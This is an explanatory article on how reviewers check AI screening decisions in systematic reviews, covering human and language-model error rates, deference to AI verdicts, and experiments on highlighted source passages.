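# Showing Reviewers the Source Passage Behind an AI Screening Decision in Systematic Reviews

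## How AI screening works and what a displayed passage is meant to do

A systematic review answers a question by combining the findings of all the research that bears on it. *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource* (Chan, He and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four steps: reviewers write a protocol that sets the question and method in advance, search the literature very broadly, cut the results down to the papers that fit the protocol, and then extract and synthesise the data. The third step is called screening. Software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now do much of it. Many of these tools display a source passage with each decision, which is a sentence or paragraph from the paper offered as the basis for keeping or rejecting it. The passage is meant to let a human reviewer check the decision, but it is not obvious that people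 catch more of the software's mistakes this way.

### Two stages and two readers

Screening happens in two stages. In title and abstract screening, reviewers see only the title and summary of each record and drop those that clearly do not fit. In full-text screening, they read the remaining papers in full. At both stages they apply eligibility criteria, the rules for which studies the review includes.

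Most of what a search turns up is irrelevant. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), which describes a browser tool for the first stage of screening, gives a median of 2,928 records per review, of which about 8% go on to full-text screening and 1% end up in the review. For a review of that size, reviewers would read some 230 papers in full and keep about 30. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, cite estimates of 0.9 minutes per abstract and 7 minutes per full paper for each reviewer. At those rates, each of two reviewers would spend roughly 44 hours on abstracts and 27 on full papers.

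Reviews use a second reader because people miss things. If two reviewers each miss one eligible study in ten, their misses are unrelated, and the review keeps any record that either of them keeps, the pair loses only one eligible study in a hundred. In practice the gain is smaller because a badly written abstract is hard for both of them, but it still depends on the two working independently. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) makes the same point about pairs of language models. There is no majority when two models disagree, so a pair can only flag disagreements or keep whatever either one keeps, and models that share training data probably share mistakes too.

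Rejecting an eligible study (a false exclusion) is usually worse than keeping an ineligible one (a false inclusion). A false inclusion wastes a few minutes, because someone will normally remove the study at the full-text stage, but a false exclusion tends to be permanent, because nobody rechecks the rejected studies. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) draws the same contrast for reviews of infectious diseases, where a missing study can skew estimates used in public policy. Researchers therefore usually report both a screener's sensitivity (also called recall), the share of eligible studies it keeps, and its specificity, the share of ineligible studies it rejects.

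### How often people and models get it wrong

Wang and colleagues studied 25 reviews from one American research center, in which two people had read each of 139,467 abstracts. They counted a decision as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies. The error rate was 10.76% overall and ranged across clinical areas from 5.76% in hematology to 21.11% in primary care.

That number combines false inclusions and false exclusions. About 18% of the records passed the abstract stage and 5.5% made it into the finished reviews, so roughly one record in eight passed and was later dropped. Each of those records has at least one vote that counts as an error. On these averages, false inclusions must make up more than half of the total. Some of them were hardly mistakes, since an abstract may not contain the detail needed to decide whether a study is eligible. The figure also leaves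 out every eligible study that both readers rejected.

Sensitivity is the more telling measure, and for humans it is not very high. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, graduate-level researchers kept 81.7% of eligible studies. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), a review lead and a team of four trained students each screened the same 1,131 records. Both kept between 82% and 83% of the 316 studies found to be eligible, but they agreed on only 72.8% of the records. These figures may overstate their sensitivity, because the researchers confirmed eligibility only for papers that at least one of four screening procedures had kept.

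Results for language models vary widely. At the high end, otto-SR, the automated workflow in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reached 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity on 32,357 records from five reviews. The humans in the same study had similar specificity (98.1%) but missed far more eligible studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, an August 2026 test on five medical reviews, found that two older models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept 90% to 100% of eligible studies at the abstract stage, while a third, Qwen 2.5, kept 77% to 89%.

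In the study by Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 achieved a recall of 82% to 83%, about the same as the humans, when it received the records in files of about a hundred. Its recall fell to 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once. Two runs with the same model, files and instructions gave different decisions on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept.

Huotala and colleagues reported the weakest results. They ran eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a sample of 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews. On average the models missed 59% of the relevant papers, while seven older models had missed 49%.

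One study reports a 3% loss of relevant papers and another reports 59%. The choice of review seems to explain more of this difference than the choice of model. On the full set of 34,528 papers, Huotala and colleagues found that individual models missed between 34% and 58% of the relevant papers, while losses in individual reviews ranged from 18% to 85%. Some of those reviews had criteria that no one could apply from an abstract, such as the venue of publication, although rewriting the criteria in seven of the reviews helped only a little. Results also depend on which human decisions the model is compared with. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept every study that the review finally included, but only 58% to 100% of the records that humans had kept at the abstract stage, depending on the batch.

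High sensitivity also tends to come with many irrelevant records. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) combined votes from several openly available models and lost no relevant abstracts in their test, but only 27.5% of the abstracts flagged were relevant. The 2,000 abstracts from which they drew the test included only 52 relevant ones, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, which used 23 medical reviews from the Cochrane Library, the best setups kept 76% to 100% of eligible studies, but fewer than one in ten of the records they flagged belonged in the review.

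So for now, a person has to check the tool's decisions. Wang and colleagues suggested that a tool with human-like error rates could replace one of the two human reviewers. This arrangement provides the benefit of a second reader only if the remaining reviewer is still able and inclined to disagree with the tool.

### One abstract and five outputs

Take an invented review that asks whether exercise classes prevent falls among older people. It accepts randomised trials (studies that assign people to treatments by chance) of exercise, in people aged 65 or over who live at home, provided the trial recorded falls. One record in the search has this invented abstract:

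> We randomly assigned 212 people aged 65 to 91, all living at home, to a 12-week balance class or to usual care. The primary outcome was walking speed at 12 weeks. Participants also kept a diary of falls for one year. The class group walked faster at 12 weeks. Balance classes can improve mobility in later life.

The trial is eligible. The tool gets it wrong and returns "exclude".

A reviewer who sees only that verdict still has to read the abstract against all the criteria to check whether it is right, just as they would without the tool.

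A highlight is the first real help because it shows the reviewer where to look. The tool colours the sentence about walking speed within the abstract. The sentence about the falls diary comes right after it, so there is a fair chance the reviewer will read that too.

A quote copies the same words into a panel beside the record. The reviewer can read through fifty quotes in a list, the team can store them as a record of why each paper was excluded, and a plain text search can confirm that the words occur in the paper. But the quote omits the neighbouring sentence, which in this case was the one that mattered.

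The tool may add a rationale, an explanation in the model's own words, such as "The trial measures walking speed, not falls, so it fails the outcome criterion." This shows the reviewer which criterion the passage is supposed to bear on and gives them a claim to dispute. But the passage supports only the part about walking speed. It doesn't support "not falls", which is a statement about the whole paper. Human reviewers explain their decisions in much the same format. *SciLitBench* paired a verbatim quote with a one-sentence reason for human full-text decisions, and when it added such pairs to the instructions as worked examples, the models' scores rose by 15%.

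The last item on the screen is a confidence score, say 0.92, which may be the hardest item to interpret. It could be the model's certainty about its answer, or the probability that the paper meets the criterion, in which case 0.92 would be inconsistent with "exclude". Because of this ambiguity, Huotala and colleagues rewrote the instructions to their models to specify that the number was the probability that a criterion was met. If low scores tend to go with mistakes, a reviewer can use them to decide which records to check most carefully. In the invented case the score is high and the verdict is wrong, so a reviewer who started with the lowest-scoring records would reach this one last, if at all.

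Tools combine these elements differently. The tool used in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) gives a verdict and a short rationale. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a system for full papers that highlights a span of text and attaches a label, a confidence score and a rationale to it. Neither display proves that the tool's decision depended on the text shown. A passage is faithful if it influenced the decision, but a tool can also find a passage after it has decided.

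### Two expectations

A displayed passage is meant to make checking faster, so that people check more often. A reviewer would spend half a minute on a paragraph instead of seven minutes on the full paper. The passage can also make some mistakes obvious. Mäntylä and colleagues examined disagreements between models and experts in six software engineering reviews. In a review of women in open source software, a model kept a paper on managing type 1 diabetes whose abstract mentioned open-source software for insulin delivery. Highlighting those words would reveal the error. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* offers some support from practice. Six epidemiologists inspected data that a model had extracted from papers and reported that its false alarms were typically easy to spot.

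On the pessimistic view, the passage directs the reviewer's attention to the one part of the paper that supports the tool's verdict. The quote about walking speed is verbatim and concerns the right criterion, so a conscientious reviewer who checks it will find nothing wrong, and may end up more convinced of a false verdict than if the tool had shown nothing. Accepting a wrong AI decision when the reviewer could have found the error is called over-reliance. *ReviseMate* (2025), which presents a tool to help scientists digest peer reviews, summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation without substantially reducing over-reliance.

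Another reason to worry about exclusions is that many rest on something missing from the paper, and a passage can only show what is there. Mäntylä and colleagues found models rejecting papers because the abstract lacked an expected word such as "contribution" or "participation", where human readers understood from context what the study was about and kept it. For such a decision, the tool can display only an irrelevant passage or none at all. If this is right, passages should help most with false inclusions and least with false exclusions, which are the more serious error in a systematic review.

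Both views could be right at different stages of screening. A good passage saves reviewers effort at the full-text stage. It saves less at the abstract stage, where the whole text takes under a minute to read, and a reviewer who reads only the highlighted sentence skips most of the evidence to save a few seconds.

### Four outcomes that studies mix up

Which expectation is right depends on what people do with the tool's errors, and much of the published evidence measures something else.

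In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) let 63 people try an AI assistant for literature reviews. In a questionnaire, 22 of them said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. That is worrying, but these answers measure stated trust in summaries and reports, and don't show how many errors those 22 people would have let through in screening.

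Agreement is the share of the tool's decisions that the reviewer accepts. Time is how long the reviewer takes. Error detection is the share of the tool's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and it is the only one of the four measures that bears directly on whether checking works. It is also the hardest to measure, because researchers need the right answer for every record and enough wrong decisions to estimate the share reliably. They can measure the other three with a survey form, a log file and a clock.

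In the pilot study in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews*, three expert reviewers agreed with the system 91% of the time, and their average time per article fell from 20 minutes to under one. They rated 99% of the explanations for included passages clear or highly clear and reported high confidence in the system's transparency. These results are easier to measure than the number of errors reviewers catch, which none of them counts. Reviewers may have been faster because they checked efficiently or because they stopped checking.

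A direct test would give experienced reviewers the same records and AI verdicts, with and without the passage, and count how many known errors they corrected in each condition. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest studies used different participants, tasks or measures.

The numbers below, also invented, show why agreement is a poor substitute. The tool has made 100 decisions to keep or reject a record, 90 right and 10 wrong. A reviewer goes through them twice, first seeing only the verdict and then, with no memory of the first round, seeing the passage as well.

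| | Verdict only | Verdict and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 90) | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong decisions accepted (of 10) | 4 | 7 |
| Agreement with the tool | 84% | 95% |
| Error detection | 60% | 30% |
| Final decisions that are correct | 86 | 91 |

When reviewers see the passage, their agreement with the tool rises by eleven percentage points and they catch half as many of its errors. A perfect reviewer would agree with 90 of this tool's 100 decisions, so a reviewer who agrees with 95% of them has missed at least five errors. Calculating this minimum requires knowing how often the tool is wrong.

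The bottom row is more awkward because overall accuracy also improves. With passages, the reviewer overturns eight fewer correct decisions, which outweighs the three extra errors they let pass. Whether this is a good trade depends on which errors they are. Suppose all ten of the tool's mistakes were false exclusions, and every correct decision the reviewer overturned was the exclusion of an ineligible paper. Without passages, the reviewer sends ten ineligible papers to full-text reading and loses four eligible studies. With passages, they send two ineligible papers and lose seven eligible studies. This saves about an hour of reading, at seven minutes a paper, but loses three more eligible studies.

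## How an AI verdict sways people who screen abstracts

The reviewer in the invented table accepted four of the tool's ten errors before seeing any passage. Screening tools usually show a passage next to a verdict, so a fair test of passages has to start by measuring how the verdict alone affects reviewers. There is little for a passage to correct if reviewers hardly notice the verdict, but if they follow it most of the time, the passage has to give them a reason to stop.

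### The authority-bias experiments

The most direct evidence comes from *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a January 2026 preprint that reports preregistered experiments, in which the researchers fixed their plans before collecting data. The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of a bachelor's degree, and Western professionals. They read abstracts and decided which to include, as in the first stage of a systematic review.

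The researchers varied two cues, the AI's opinion and the journal's prestige. They randomly assigned each participant to receive AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Every participant saw some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a non-prestigious one and some with no journal information. The study therefore compares different people to measure the AI's effect, but compares decisions by the same person to measure the journal's effect.

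AI appraisals shifted decisions strongly and consistently in all three groups. Journal prestige had a much smaller effect, mainly leading people to include more irrelevant abstracts when these carried a prestigious label. The contrast is more striking because the design made an effect of journal prestige easier to detect. It compared each person's decisions across journal labels, which removed much of the noise from differences in how strict screeners are.

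The weak prestige effect also fits earlier work on a related cue, where authors work rather than where they publish. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts that differed in the author's stated country and institution. The researchers found little sign that status swayed the ratings.

The size of the AI effect is harder to pin down. The preprint's abstract calls it strong but gives no effect sizes. It also doesn't separate relevant from irrelevant abstracts, or correct from incorrect AI verdicts. For a systematic review, that breakdown matters more than the average, because the same deference has four different consequences:

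| | AI recommends the abstract | AI disapproves of the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant abstract | Following the AI keeps an eligible study | Following the AI causes a false exclusion |
| Irrelevant abstract | Following the AI causes a false inclusion | Following the AI saves a full-text check |

A strong average effect could come mostly from reviewers including irrelevant abstracts that the AI had marked for inclusion, or from the more serious mistake of excluding relevant ones that it had marked for exclusion.

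Following an AI is also not necessarily a bias. A person who finds 82% of eligible studies would do well to defer to a tool that finds 97%. Deference is a mistake when the advice carries no information about relevance, which would have been the case in this experiment if each participant received the same kind of appraisal for relevant and irrelevant abstracts. But participants couldn't have known this at the start. An AI that gives every abstract a favourable appraisal should eventually look suspicious, so a real tool that gives a believable mix of verdicts might sway people more than this one did.

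Nor does the abstract mention whether the AI gave a reason or quoted the text. If it gave a bare verdict, the experiments measure the deference that a passage would have to overcome, and they leave open whether a passage could do it. If it gave reasons, they measure the combined pull of the verdict and the reasons. (Other researchers have tried the reverse and shown crowd workers highlights with no verdict.)

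### Suggestions that come without reasons

The word "authority" in the title implies that people defer to the AI because they think it has expertise. They might instead be anchoring, which means staying close to the first plausible answer they see, regardless of its source. Comparing the three AI conditions can't show which explanation is right, because no group received the same opinion from a person or an unnamed source.

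An experiment on a different task comes closer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to sort quotes from community conversations by theme. A quote might be about vaccine hesitancy, for instance, or about the influence of friends and family. Some workers saw only the quote. Others also saw themes that a language model had suggested, with no reasons attached. The suggestions appeared as plain text, as plain text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form. (The highlight marked the suggested answer, so it was not a source passage.)

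The workers accepted the suggestions so readily that the overall distribution of themes changed. They rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not the interface mentioned AI. These ratings don't measure how often the workers followed the suggestions, but they give little reason to think that the workers followed them because of the AI label. If anchoring explains most of the effect, telling reviewers that a tool is fallible addresses only part of the problem.

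The suggestions didn't save time either. In the main dataset, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Some of the increase may come from an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. Workers with suggestions still reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They did no better or worse on built-in comprehension checks, which workers failed 11.6% of the time overall.

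A bare suggestion can raise reviewers' confidence, so a tool that shows a verdict and a passage may make them more confident even if the passage contributes nothing. If a study asks reviewers how confident they feel, comparing those who use the tool with unaided reviewers would count some of the verdict's effect as the passage's.

Sorting quotes by theme has no single right answer, and trial workers agreed with each other only to a low or moderate degree, so the experiment can't show how many errors people let through. When Schroeder and colleagues used the AI-assisted answers as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Screening studies can overstate a tool's accuracy in the same way if their list of eligible papers comes from reviewers who had already seen the tool's verdicts, because every false exclusion those reviewers accepted counts as correct.

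### Whether training protects reviewers

There are good reasons to expect trained reviewers to be more resistant. Someone who helped write the protocol knows what each criterion is for, and can often tell that an abstract qualifies even if it lacks the expected words. Experienced reviewers have usually also heard that these tools make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's errors in a task outside screening.

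There is little evidence that expertise protects screeners from being swayed by an AI verdict. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* found a consistent AI effect across students and professionals, although the professionals were not necessarily trained screeners. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), a field experiment on choosing between innovations, also found similar effects for experts and non-experts.

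*Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries* (Lee and Song, October 2026) reviewed how published studies decide which patients with a common pelvic fracture need surgery. Song, an orthopaedic surgeon, was the only human screener and used ChatGPT to help. At the abstract stage, ChatGPT received 116 records and proposed excluding 77, giving an exclusion code, a reason and the supporting text from the abstract for each. Song reviewed all 77 proposals and confirmed every one.

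During peer review, Lee checked ten of these exclusions, chosen at random, without knowing the original decisions. They were mixed with other records, including five that had gone forward to full-text reading, so Lee couldn't guess how many were exclusions. Lee would have sent two of the ten forward, and both were eligible. Song then rescreened the other 75, this time without the AI's proposals, and sent eight forward, of which four were eligible.

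So the tool had made at least six false exclusions at this stage, and the expert had caught none of them. The two surgeons later picked out all six from titles and abstracts, so a reader could have found the errors at the time. The expert's failure to do so was over-reliance in the strict sense. The original workflow had found 31 of the 37 reports now known to be eligible, or 84%. A single human finds about the same share in the studies described earlier, so the expert and AI together did no better than one reader would be expected to do alone.

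The case has no comparison group and can't isolate the cause. Song knew on the second pass that the first had missed studies, which would make anyone more generous. Another surgeon might have rejected the same six abstracts without any AI. The case also doesn't measure the effect of a bare verdict, since the proposals included both a reason and a passage. But Song went from no overrides among 77 to eight among 75 using the same criteria, which is what strong deference would look like. The supporting text did not prompt a single override on the first pass. The case is also a small example of the answer-key trap, because until the recheck, the tool appeared correct on all 77 exclusions in the review's own records.

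Ordinary screening may be even harder, because wrong exclusions are likely to be rarer. Nearly one in 13 of the exclusions that Song confirmed was wrong. In a review of median size, with 2,928 records of which about 29 are eligible, a tool that finds 90% of the eligible records would reject about 2,700, three of them wrongly. A reviewer who checked them all would see about 900 correct rejections for every wrong one. The reviewer would have good reason to trust the tool but very little practice at finding its mistakes.

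### Two reviewers who see the same verdict

Song worked alone, but the recommended practice is to have two readers. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarises three earlier studies of human screeners, with between 4 and 58 reviewers each. Individuals found 47% to 90% of eligible studies where this was reported, but pairs missed an estimated 0% to 1%. If a second reader helps that much, an AI that sways each reader a little may not matter much.

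A shared verdict sways both reviewers in the same direction on the same record. In the earlier example, each reviewer misses one eligible study in ten, and together they lose only one in a hundred. Suppose both now use a tool that wrongly rejects ten of those hundred studies, and each accepts a wrong rejection six times out of ten. If they still err independently, they both accept 36% of the wrong rejections, and the review loses about four studies. If both find the same wrong rejections plausible, it loses six. Either way, the pair loses several times as many studies as it did without the tool, even if it keeps all of the other 90.

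Agreement between reviewers and the tool doesn't show whether the reviewers are deferring to it. In *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, two reviewers used Claude to sort 687 records, with a one-line reason for each decision. Claude proposed excluding 663. The team re-screened a random 66 of these and agreed with Claude every time. Either a faultless tool or complete deference would produce that result. A sample of this size could also miss wrongly excluded studies by chance. If the 663 exclusions had included six eligible studies, as many as Lee and Song found, a random 66 would have contained none of them about 53% of the time.

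Reviewers keep their independence if they decide without seeing the tool's answer. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, a 2019 study, had five human teams screen the same abstracts and tested what happened when an older program took the place of one screener. With the first team, the program missed 31 of the 32 eligible studies, while the human screener working alone missed seven. Together, they disagreed on 126 of 2,172 abstracts and also missed seven eligible studies, so the program's wrong rejections didn't reduce the number found, but the program didn't add to it either.

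## Highlighted passages in abstract screening by crowd workers

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) studied highlighting by itself, without showing workers a verdict. Crowd workers were given real abstracts with part of the text coloured and asked whether each paper met one eligibility criterion. The study also controlled the quality of the highlights, so it comes closest to showing how a misleading passage affects someone screening abstracts.

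The abstracts came from a set of more than 900 that experts had already labelled for a systematic review. The two criteria, as worded in *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019), were whether the paper describes a study that "involves older adults (60+)" and whether it describes one that "involves technology for online social interactions". The researchers used 135 abstracts for the age criterion, of which 54% met it, and 150 for the technology criterion, of which 40% did. For comparison, other workers read Amazon reviews and said whether each was about a book.

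The age criterion is quicker to check than the technology criterion because a worker can scan for a number or a phrase such as "older adults". Without highlights, workers took a median of 12.75 seconds per abstract to check age and 32.52 seconds to check technology.

### Grading the highlights and mixing them

To collect good and bad highlights, the researchers first asked crowd workers to classify the documents and mark the text that justified their answers. Two researchers then sorted the resulting 2,722 highlights into four grades. A good highlight contains enough information to make the right decision. A suboptimal one could help, but a better fragment exists. A neutral one contains no information about the criterion, and a bad one could lead the reader to the wrong answer.

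In the invented falls trial, the tool wrongly decided that the study had not recorded falls. For that criterion, the sentence about the falls diary would be a good highlight, the words "usual care" would be neutral, and the sentence about walking speed would be bad, even though it is a verbatim quote about the trial's outcomes.

The two graders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.87 on the age criterion and 0.72 on technology. Their few disagreements were mostly between neighbouring grades, such as good and suboptimal, so they rarely affected the next step, in which the researchers counted good and suboptimal highlights as useful and the other two grades as useless.

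They then built six conditions and randomly assigned each worker to one. In four, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights and the rest had useless ones. For example, a page in the 33% condition showed three abstracts, one with a useful highlight and two with useless ones. When an abstract lacked the required kind of highlight, the researchers made one. The fifth condition combined all the highlights collected for a document and coloured any word that at least a third of the earlier workers had marked. The more workers had marked a word, the stronger its colour. The sixth, the baseline, showed plain text.

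Each worker could judge up to 18 documents, three per page. The first page tested them on documents with known answers, and each later page included one hidden test question. The instructions said only that the highlights might help.

### Faster decisions without better ones

The first experiment collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 workers. Workers were not significantly more accurate with good highlights than with plain text. On the age criterion, median accuracy was 78% when every highlight was useful and 67% without highlights, but the overall difference among the six conditions was not statistically significant. The median was the same either way on the technology criterion (67%) and on Amazon reviews (94%).

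The median accuracy is a coarse measure here because workers on the technology criterion gave fewer than nine judgements each on average. Each person's accuracy could therefore take only a few values, and 67% is two right out of three. Someone who answered "no" to every abstract would have scored 56%. A modest benefit from good highlights might not show up in these figures.

The evidence that useless highlights do harm is also weaker than the study's summary suggests. Ramírez and colleagues conclude that bad highlighting hurt accuracy consistently across all three datasets, but on age no difference was significant. On technology, the only significant difference was between workers who saw only useful highlights and those who saw only useless ones, and neither group differed significantly from the plain-text baseline. Amazon reviews was the only dataset where a highlighted condition, the 33%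 one, did significantly worse than the baseline.

The results for time are clearer. On technology, workers were significantly faster with nearly every kind of highlighting than with plain text. Workers shown only useful highlights were also faster on Amazon reviews, taking a median of 9.45 seconds instead of 15.62. On the age criterion, even the best condition saved only a third of a second, probably because workers could already find the relevant phrase by scanning.

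### What the F1 scores can support

The most alarming numbers in the study are F1 scores, which the researchers calculated separately for each grade of highlight. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of kept records that are eligible. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct inclusions / (2 × correct inclusions + false inclusions + false exclusions)

F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so it can be converted into errors per correct inclusion. On the technology criterion, F1 was .717 without highlights, or about 8 errors for every 10 correct inclusions. With bad highlights it was .551, .333 or .178, depending on the condition, or about 16, 40 or 92 errors per 10.

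The researchers did not publish the number of judgements behind each score. Ramírez (2021), in *Strategies for addressing performance concerns and bias in designing, running, and reporting*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, gives the number of workers in each condition. There were 4,014 judgements on this criterion from 464 workers, so if workers in every condition gave the same average number, the totals can be estimated:

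| Condition | Workers | Judgements (estimate) | F1, bad | F1, neutral | F1, suboptimal | F1, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% useful | 75 | 650 | .333 | .700 | – | – |
| 33% useful | 84 | 730 | .178 | .685 | .589 | .731 |
| 66% useful | 73 | 630 | .551 | .681 | .556 | .725 |
| 100% useful | 86 | 740 | – | – | .710 | .744 |
| Combined highlights | 69 | 600 | .727 for all grades together | | | |
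| No highlights | 77 | 670 | .717 | | | |

Useless highlights account for all 650 judgements in the 0% condition, about 490 in the 33% condition and about 210 in the 66% condition. Those judgements are split between bad and neutral highlights in unknown proportions. If a quarter of them involved bad highlights, the score of .551 in the 66% condition is based on about 50 judgements, and changing five answers could raise it to nearly .70. So the order of the three scores for bad highlights probably means little. But all three are below the baseline, which would be a strange coincidence if bad highlights had no effect.

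But a low F1 doesn't have to mean that workers made more mistakes, because F1 also depends on how many of the abstracts are relevant. Suppose a screener keeps 75% of relevant abstracts and rejects 75% of irrelevant ones. This screener makes 25 errors on any 100 abstracts, but scores .71 if 40 of them are relevant, which is close to the baseline in the table, and .23 if only five are. The baseline score covers all the abstracts, while each score for bad highlights covers only the abstracts that had one. If bad highlights fell mostly on irrelevant abstracts, for example because the text contained a phrase about social media that looked relevant, some of the drop comes from the smaller share of relevant abstracts.

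The formula also treats false inclusions and false exclusions alike, so the scores can't show whether bad highlights made workers include irrelevant papers or exclude relevant ones. The individual judgements are public, so anyone could work out the mix of abstracts and the direction of the errors.

The scores for neutral highlights, .681 to .700, are more reassuring. A highlight unrelated to the criterion seems to do little harm, perhaps because the reader sees at once that it doesn't answer the question and reads on, whereas a bad highlight appears to answer it.

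Scores with good highlights were one to three points above the baseline on all three datasets. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since the baseline can vary that much between experiments. On the age criterion, the baseline score was .830 in the first experiment and .858 in the third.

### Longer pages

The second experiment tested whether highlights help more when the work is tiring. It used only long abstracts and the technology criterion, and compared plain text with text in which 83% of the highlights were useful. Some workers got six abstracts on a page instead of three, and others got up to twelve pages instead of six.

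With highlights, median decision time on the six-abstract pages fell 44%, from 23.43 seconds to 13.09. In the version with more pages, it fell from 31.45 seconds to 20.65. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights in both versions.

Highlighting appeared to save time without reducing accuracy, but many workers on the six-abstract version quit before submitting their first page. Only 23% of those assigned to plain text went on to do the task, compared with 41% of those who saw highlights. Ramírez and colleagues point out that the plain-text group may therefore have contained more committed workers, which would hide a gain in accuracy from highlighting. This difference could also exaggerate the time saved, because less committed workers probably read faster with or without highlights. The task with more pages may give a fairer estimate, a 34% reduction in time, because the researchers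 reported no such gap in dropout there.

Saving about ten seconds an abstract would save roughly eight hours over the 2,928 records of a median review. However, the researchers did not report how workers did on the one abstract in six that had a useless highlight. Among the conditions with known flaws in the highlights, the one that included these abstracts most resembles a tool that is usually right.

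### Highlights made by software

In the third experiment, 1,035 workers made 8,129 judgements using highlights from three programs. BertSum and Refresh are summarisers, which pick the sentences that best represent a text, regardless of what the reader wants to find out. Bert-QA is a question-answering model, which looks for the passage that answers a given question.

The researchers graded the three programs' highlights as useful for only 18% to 49% of the abstracts, with Refresh lowest on the technology criterion and Bert-QA highest on the age criterion. Workers were not significantly more accurate with any program's highlights than with plain text.

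On the technology criterion, these mostly useless highlights still made workers faster, but F1 fell from .733 with plain text to between .677 and .684, depending on the program. It was still only .712 when the researchers kept just the good machine highlights. A team that measured only speed would have concluded that such a tool worked.

A survey might have misled them too. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 271 crowd workers to decide which of three news articles a summary described. People shown highlights from BERTSum were slower and less accurate than those who saw only the software's similarity scores. People shown highlights designed for the task, which marked details in each article that resembled details in the summary, were faster and more accurate than the scores-only group. Yet in every group shown highlights, an overwhelming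 number of participants said the highlights had helped.

The gain in accuracy is an exception to what Ramírez and colleagues found, and the task may explain it. On the hard questions, three articles on the same topic differed only in small details, and participants had a time limit, so they could easily overlook the detail that settled the answer. Someone who spends half a minute on a short abstract has probably seen every sentence, so a highlight is less likely to show them something they missed. If so, good passages are more likely to improve accuracy at the full-text stage than in abstract screening.

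### Abstracts with nothing to highlight

Ramírez and colleagues noticed that Bert-QA selected text as evidence even when an abstract contained none. For a question about technology for online social interactions, it would select the closest match in an abstract on another topic, which could be a bad highlight. They suggested that in such cases it would be better to highlight text that shows the paper's actual focus, or nothing.

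This problem is bigger in a real review than in their sample, where about half of the abstracts were relevant. In a median review, some 92% of records fail at the abstract stage. Many of those contain a passage that meets one criterion, and some contain a sentence that clearly rules them out, such as one saying that all participants were children. For the others, a tool that must always show supporting text will produce a near miss. It could then do harm at both ends, by making irrelevant records look eligible and by teaching reviewers that highlights mean little. (A later section takes up the related difficulty of supporting an exclusion with a quote.)

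Current models are far better than Bert-QA at reading comprehension, but choosing the right passage is still a different skill from judging the whole document. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had language models mark the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles and found a sizeable mismatch with the highlights of human assessors, who had marked all the relevant text and nothing else. The models struggled most when only a small passage in a long article was relevant or when the relevant text was scattered. When judging whole documents, some models marked too many as relevant, while larger and newer ones marked too few.

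The study doesn't show how often a current model marks something in a document that contains nothing relevant. The researchers could have treated an empty answer as a judgement of "not relevant", but they asked about relevance separately because they thought a request to highlight relevant text in an irrelevant document would resemble a trick question. A screening tool that requests a supporting passage for every record makes that kind of request most of the time, since most records are irrelevant.

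### Why useless highlights were quicker than mixed ones

Oddly, workers in the first experiment who saw only useless highlights decided faster than those who saw one useful highlight for every two useless ones. On the technology criterion they were the fastest group, with a median of 18.51 seconds.

Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers with useless highlights learned to ignore them and read the rest of the text, while workers with a mixture had to decide each time whether a highlight deserved attention. That explains why the mixture was slow, but not why workers with useless highlights were so much faster than workers with none. A person who ignores the highlights is reading plain text, which took a median of 32.52 seconds.

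Any colour on the page may encourage skimming, which would be consistent with nearly every highlighted condition being faster than plain text on this criterion, whatever the quality of the highlights. The timing may also have missed some of the reading. The software timed each decision from the workers' clicks on the answers, so someone who read all three abstracts on a page before answering could produce one long time and two very short ones, and the median would reflect the short ones. If highlights made people more likely to work this way, part of the apparent time saving is an artefact.

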